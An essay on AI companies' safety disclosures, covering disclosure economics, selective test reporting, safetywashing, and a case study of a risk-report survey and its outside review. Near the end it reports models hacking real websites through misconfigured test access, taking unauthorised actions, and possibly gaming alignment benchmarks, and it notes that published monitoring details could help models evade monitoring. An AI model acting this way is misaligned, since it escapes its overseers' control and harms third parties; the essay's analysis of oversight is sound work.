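A company with a dangerous model and a company with a safe one can both publish a long report, invite an evaluator and describe the risk as low. Those steps alone offer only reassurance, whereas transparency lets the audience find out if the company is wrong. Whether the public gets transparency or reassurance depends partly on what companies gain by publishing and by keeping quiet. According to a well-known economic argument, honest sellers with good products should expose the rest even if no law requires it.

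### Why silence ought to be bad news

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains the argument with boxes of apples. A seller knows how many apples are in a closed box that can hold up to 100. The seller may say nothing, but cannot get away with lying, because the buyer can count the apples afterwards and demand a refund. Suppose five sellers have boxes containing 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 apples.

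1. If nobody labels a box, buyers pay for the average, which is 50 apples.
2. The sellers with 75 and 100 apples lose money this way, so they label their boxes.
3. The unlabelled boxes now contain 25 apples on average, so the seller with 50 adds a label.
4. The last two boxes average 12.5 apples, so the seller with 25 adds one too.
5. Only the empty box has no label, and buyers can work out that it is empty.

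Economists call this unravelling, and it applies to vague statements too. If a seller promises "at least six apples", buyers should expect exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. Grossman showed that the result holds even for a monopolist, and Paul Milgrom published a similar argument in the same year. If this reasoning held for AI, readers could treat every missing test result as a failed test.

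Most of the conditions for unravelling don't hold for AI. One is that buyers can check the seller's claims. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's boast of being the best ulcer doctor in the world. A public benchmark score is like the diamond's weight, but a statement that a model poses little risk is closer to the boast. For qualities that are hard to describe, Grossman suggests a warranty. A buyer who cannot judge how well a car is built can still tell when it breaks down, and should be suspicious of a seller who won't pay for repairs. An AI company could cover a customer's losses from faulty code in the same way. But no company could pay for a pandemic, so warranties help least with the catastrophic risks that system cards discuss.

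The seller must also know how good the product is, as Asseyer and Weksler note in *Certification Design with Common Values*. AI developers find out by testing, and some may not have tested. Suppose that half of 100 companies have a dangerous model. Sixty companies test theirs, and the 30 that get a good result publish it. The 70 silent companies then include 30 that are hiding a bad result and 40 that never tested, of which 20 have a dangerous model. The chance that a silent company has a dangerous model is therefore 71% (50/70), which is higher than the initial 50% but far from the certainty that unravelling predicts. A company that hides a bad result looks no worse than one that has no result. Forcing companies to publish every result would prevent them from hiding bad ones, but would also give some of them a reason not to test.

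The argument also requires that a company with good news have no reason to withhold it. When details could help a competitor or an attacker, a safe company has a good reason to keep quiet, and a dangerous company can give the same reason. Everyone must also agree on what counts as good news. All of Grossman's buyers want more apples, but an AI's ability to find flaws in software attracts customers and worries regulators.

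Finally, unravelling works only if the audience is suspicious of silence. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested this in the laboratory. One player learned a secret number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a second player or stay silent, but could not lie. The first player earned more when the second guessed high, and the second earned more for an accurate guess. If unravelling had worked, every player with a number above 1 would have shown it. Instead, players showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, and many guessers were not suspicious enough when they saw nothing. If a guesser responds to silence with 2.5, for example, players with a 1 or a 2 gain by hiding their number.

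How much the first players withheld depended strongly on how they expected the guessers to react. Those expectations were right on average, so the players were not hiding numbers by mistake. Jin and colleagues found that guessers were too trusting when they did not get repeated feedback. Readers of AI companies' reports rarely get such feedback, since they seldom find out what a company left out.

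### Three clean results out of ten

A company can reassure a trusting audience without lying, by publishing only favorable test results. Suppose a flawed system has a 50% chance of passing each of ten independent safety tests. The chance that it passes fewer than three is (1 + 10 + 45)/1,024, or about 5.5%, so the company will have at least three passes to publish about 95% of the time. The chance that it passes all ten is 1/1,024, or about 0.1%, so publishing every result would almost always reveal a failure.

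The last column gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the published results favour a sound system over this one, assuming the sound system passes each test 95% of the time.

| What the company publishes | Probability if flawed | Probability if sound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three clean results, picked from ten tests | 94.5% | Almost 100% | 1.06 |
| Three clean results on three tests named in advance | 12.5% | 86% | 6.9 |
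| All ten results, one of them a failure | 1.0% | 32% | 32 |
| All ten results, all clean | 0.1% | 60% | 613 |

In a press release, the first two rows could appear as the same three sentences. The second has value as evidence only because the company committed to particular tests. The company in the third row, which admits that its system failed one of ten tests, has given far better evidence that its system is sound than a company that reports only three successes.

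If all ten tests share an unrealistic setup, a flawed system may pass them all for the same reason, and the last ratio would be much smaller than 613.

### Openness that misleads

Results can also be true and complete but support a weaker conclusion than the one the company draws from them. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Ren and colleagues described one way this happens. They combined models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one measure of general capability and compared it with the models' scores on safety benchmarks. Many of the safety scores were strongly correlated with capability, including those on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A company could therefore announce progress on safety after training a larger model, without having done any work on safety.

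Suppose that, across many models, truthfulness scores rise 8 points for every 10-point rise in capability. If a new model gains 20 points in capability and 18 in truthfulness, 16 of those 18 points are expected from the capability gain alone. The other two might be due to the company's work on honesty. The whole gain can still benefit users, who get fewer wrong answers whatever the cause. But it is poor evidence about dangers that grow as models improve. Ren and colleagues found that models did worse on a test of hazardous knowledge as they became more capable, so a company's choice of safety benchmark can determine whether its new model appears safer or more dangerous than the last.

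Companies can also choose among explanations. One common way to explain a complicated model is to build a simple set of rules that makes nearly the same decisions. In *Fairwashing* (2019), Aïvodji and colleagues wrote a program that searches many such sets of rules for ones that closely match an unfair model but look fair. It found such sets for models trained on data about income and reoffending.

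An explanation can closely match a model's decisions and still hide a difference in how the model treats two groups. Suppose a bank's model approves 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and the bank explains it with a set of rules that approves 50 of each. The rules can agree with the model on 180 of the 200 applicants, so the bank could truthfully call the explanation 90% accurate, even though it shows no difference between men and women. An outsider who wants to know whether the bank favours men should ask for the model's approval rates, which can be calculated without explaining how the model works.

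A customer usually gets even less, only one decision and one reason. Le Merrer and Trédan (2020), in *Remote explainability faces the bouncer problem*, compare the customer to a guest whom a nightclub bouncer turns away because of her race. The bouncer blames her shoes. She can't refute this, because a bouncer who cared only about shoes could have given the same answer. They proved that a remote user of an automated service is in the same position. For any single decision, the operator can invent a rule that uses only legitimate information and leads to the same result, if necessary by adding an exception that fits this customer, and then present it as the real rule. The reason is consistent with the decision, so the user has no contradiction to point to.

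A second case can expose a lie about the reason for a decision. If one guest is told he can't come in because of his shoes, but another gets in wearing identical shoes, the shoes were not the reason. But finding two cases that contradict each other may take many attempts, and most people apply for a loan only once. They would have to compare their cases with those of other applicants, or rely on an auditor who can submit as many applications as necessary.

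### Marks of transparency

These examples suggest what to look for in a disclosure. The claim should be precise enough to fail. No single test result contradicts "our model is safe", but one could contradict "our model cannot do the work of an entry-level researcher". The company should also choose the tests and the pass mark before it sees the results. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, doubts that developers will keep to their pass marks. If a model technically crossed a danger threshold but seemed harmless, he would expect the company to change the threshold or find some other way around it. (He also expects leading companies to act on an obvious danger that falls short of a threshold.)

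The company should publish every result, with the number of attempts and tests, and if it has to withhold something, it should say so. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* states at the start that it notes every redaction important to its conclusions. Anthropic (2025) went further with its pilot risk report, showing all the redacted text to METR and an internal review team and asking both whether the redactions were appropriate.

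Disclosing unwelcome findings is another sign of transparency. In its report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security, and wrote that this standard of rigour would not be enough for much more capable models. In its August 2026 risk report, it disclosed that contractors had exchanged 133 million messages with its models over eleven months with the bioweapon filters off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. thezvi had been sceptical of regular risk reports but changed his mind because Anthropic revealed so much that it could have kept to itself. He adds the condition that Anthropic is not silently omitting the worst, and readers cannot check that.

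Corrections should have dates and describe what changed. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the summary of its Fable 5 system card, which had called the alignment risk "low" where the body of the card called it "very low". In the same list of corrections, Anthropic disclosed that the card had described a grading improvement the company had not yet made when it ran the tests. Without the list, a reader who compared the two versions of the card might have thought Anthropic had quietly lowered its risk estimate.

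The last mark of transparency is outside access, on terms that let outsiders find problems and report them. It matters most because the other marks depend largely on the company's word. A reader cannot tell from a report that the company ran only ten tests, or that it chose them in advance, unless someone outside the company saw the records or the company publicly filed its plan beforehand.

A company could imitate several of these marks, for example by admitting trivial faults or making very precise claims about matters that worry nobody. The marks also don't indicate how large the risk is.

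### Publishing the evidence itself

In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident, argued that most discussion about verifying companies' safety claims was premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), she writes that the claims are too vague to verify or disprove, and that no company's claims cover all the important questions about losing control of AI. There is no settled way to measure whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment benchmarks, but training may simply have taught the models to do well on them.

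Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce much more evidence and to publish as much of it as possible. Readers could then examine the evidence and reach their own conclusions, so they would have to trust the investigators' honesty but not their judgement. Cotra expects three benefits. Companies would learn from one another how to train and monitor models safely, which they now do mostly through public documents because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially awkward. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from going faster, could help set safety standards. Other experts could tell which evaluators are competent, so a company would gain less by hiring a friendly one.

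The Hugging Face report has a published appendix on methods, but the investigators did not publish their code or the instructions they gave to their AI analysts. Cotra thinks a careful reader's interpretation of the report is about as good as her own. That seems generous, because the investigators had the transcripts and the reader has only selected quotations and paraphrases. But a reader can at least see which conclusions depend on which passages, and can disagree about what those passages mean.

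Publishing evidence can help attackers and competitors, and it can spoil a test if the questions end up in training data. A precise account of how a company monitors its AI agents might even help a future model trained on it to avoid the monitoring. Cotra accepts that investigators will have to redact some information to protect intellectual property.

Disclosing working details, such as code, prompts and filter settings, poses the greatest security risk. Disclosing the number of tests, the wording of a survey question or the number of people who did not answer it poses much less risk, so a company needs a better reason than security to withhold these facts.

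### A survey of sixteen people

The five-page section on automated research in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) shows why such small facts matter. The worry is that AI could take over researchers' work and greatly speed up progress in fields such as weapons or AI itself, which could upset the balance of power or leave people unable to control the result. Anthropic rated the risk of such a catastrophe as "very low" because it judged that Claude Opus 4.6, its most capable model at the time, was far from able to automate this research fully.

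Anthropic also published evidence that pointed the other way. Opus 4.6 reached or nearly reached the top score on most tasks in one internal set of research tests. On another, it scored 0.613, and Anthropic had set 0.6 as the score below which it would rule out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher. Because most of its tests could no longer rule this out, Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff. It asked them whether there was a more than 50% chance that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. The report gives the result as "None of the participants believed Claude Opus 4.6 meets the threshold as defined."

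METR examined the section with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five of the 16 people surveyed had at first given a different answer, as the model's system card had disclosed. Anthropic contacted those five and concluded that they had been thinking of another threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never directly answered the question, so Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one. An accurate summary would have been that, after the follow-up, 15 people put the chance below 50% and one did not answer.

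One answer out of 16 would not have changed the conclusion. The answer options were a more serious problem. The lowest was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so even a unanimous survey could not have shown that the chance was very low. Sixteen people who each thought the chance was 45% would have produced the same result as 16 who thought it was one in a thousand. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

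Anthropic also followed up only with the people whose answers implied a higher risk, so the check was much more likely to lower the count than to raise it. METR had no reason to think that anyone had felt strong pressure, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations. Staff read in the survey's introduction that their answers would help to rule a danger level in or out, and the heading above the main question referred to abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR already doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their work, because of its own experiments with software developers.

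Even a perfect survey that ruled out full automation would not rule out the danger. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction of research.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, based on its own tests and on months of use without any credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research. METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's rating if it had seen only the evidence in the original report, so the report did not give readers good enough grounds to believe the rating.

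By the marks above, the section does fairly well on unwelcome findings and outside access, and badly on the count of results. The threshold was precise, but the survey could not test the claim that Anthropic based on it. Readers of the system card could learn about the five changed answers but not the missing one, which came to light because Anthropic told METR. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review, but it did not use that right or ask for any redactions. METR wrote one version of its review about the report as it stood on 27 April and another that allowed for the corrections it expected Anthropic to make. It recommends the first, which keeps the mistake on record.

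### From "very low" to "low"

In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes situations. In February it had called this risk "very low but not negligible", and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the new rating was "low". The change did not concern the automated-research rating that METR had reviewed.

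Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the disclosure of incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic says that in some of these, the instructions told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. According to thezvi, the models had unintended access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic noticed only when the events at OpenAI prompted it to search its old records.

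On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute reported a separate incident, in which Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions after testers deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* blames the incidents partly on the company's security and partly on the models, which reasoned their way to conclusions that suited them and were willing to take harmful actions.

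According to thezvi, the detailed argument in the August report still supports a rating of "very low", but Anthropic chose "low" as a precaution because it was less sure of the argument. He agrees with the higher rating but finds parts of the argument weak. For example, the company relies on its monitoring to detect dangerous model behavior, and that monitoring missed these incidents. He also points out that the trust that helps oversee Anthropic could have asked for an outside review of the August report and did not. Anthropic did agree to let METR investigate the first group of incidents for eight weeks. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts from outside the period when the incidents occurred and to employees, who may share confidential information.

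The tests behind the August report are also less reliable. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident than before in its assessment of Model 2, an unreleased internal model, because its most concrete tests no longer register improvements. In February, the same problem led the company to rely on the opinions of 16 people.

Anthropic raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low", which is some evidence that its ratings depend on what it finds, and so that a rating of "very low" would have been informative. But neither rating gives a probability, so a reader cannot tell whether the estimated risk doubled or grew a hundredfold.
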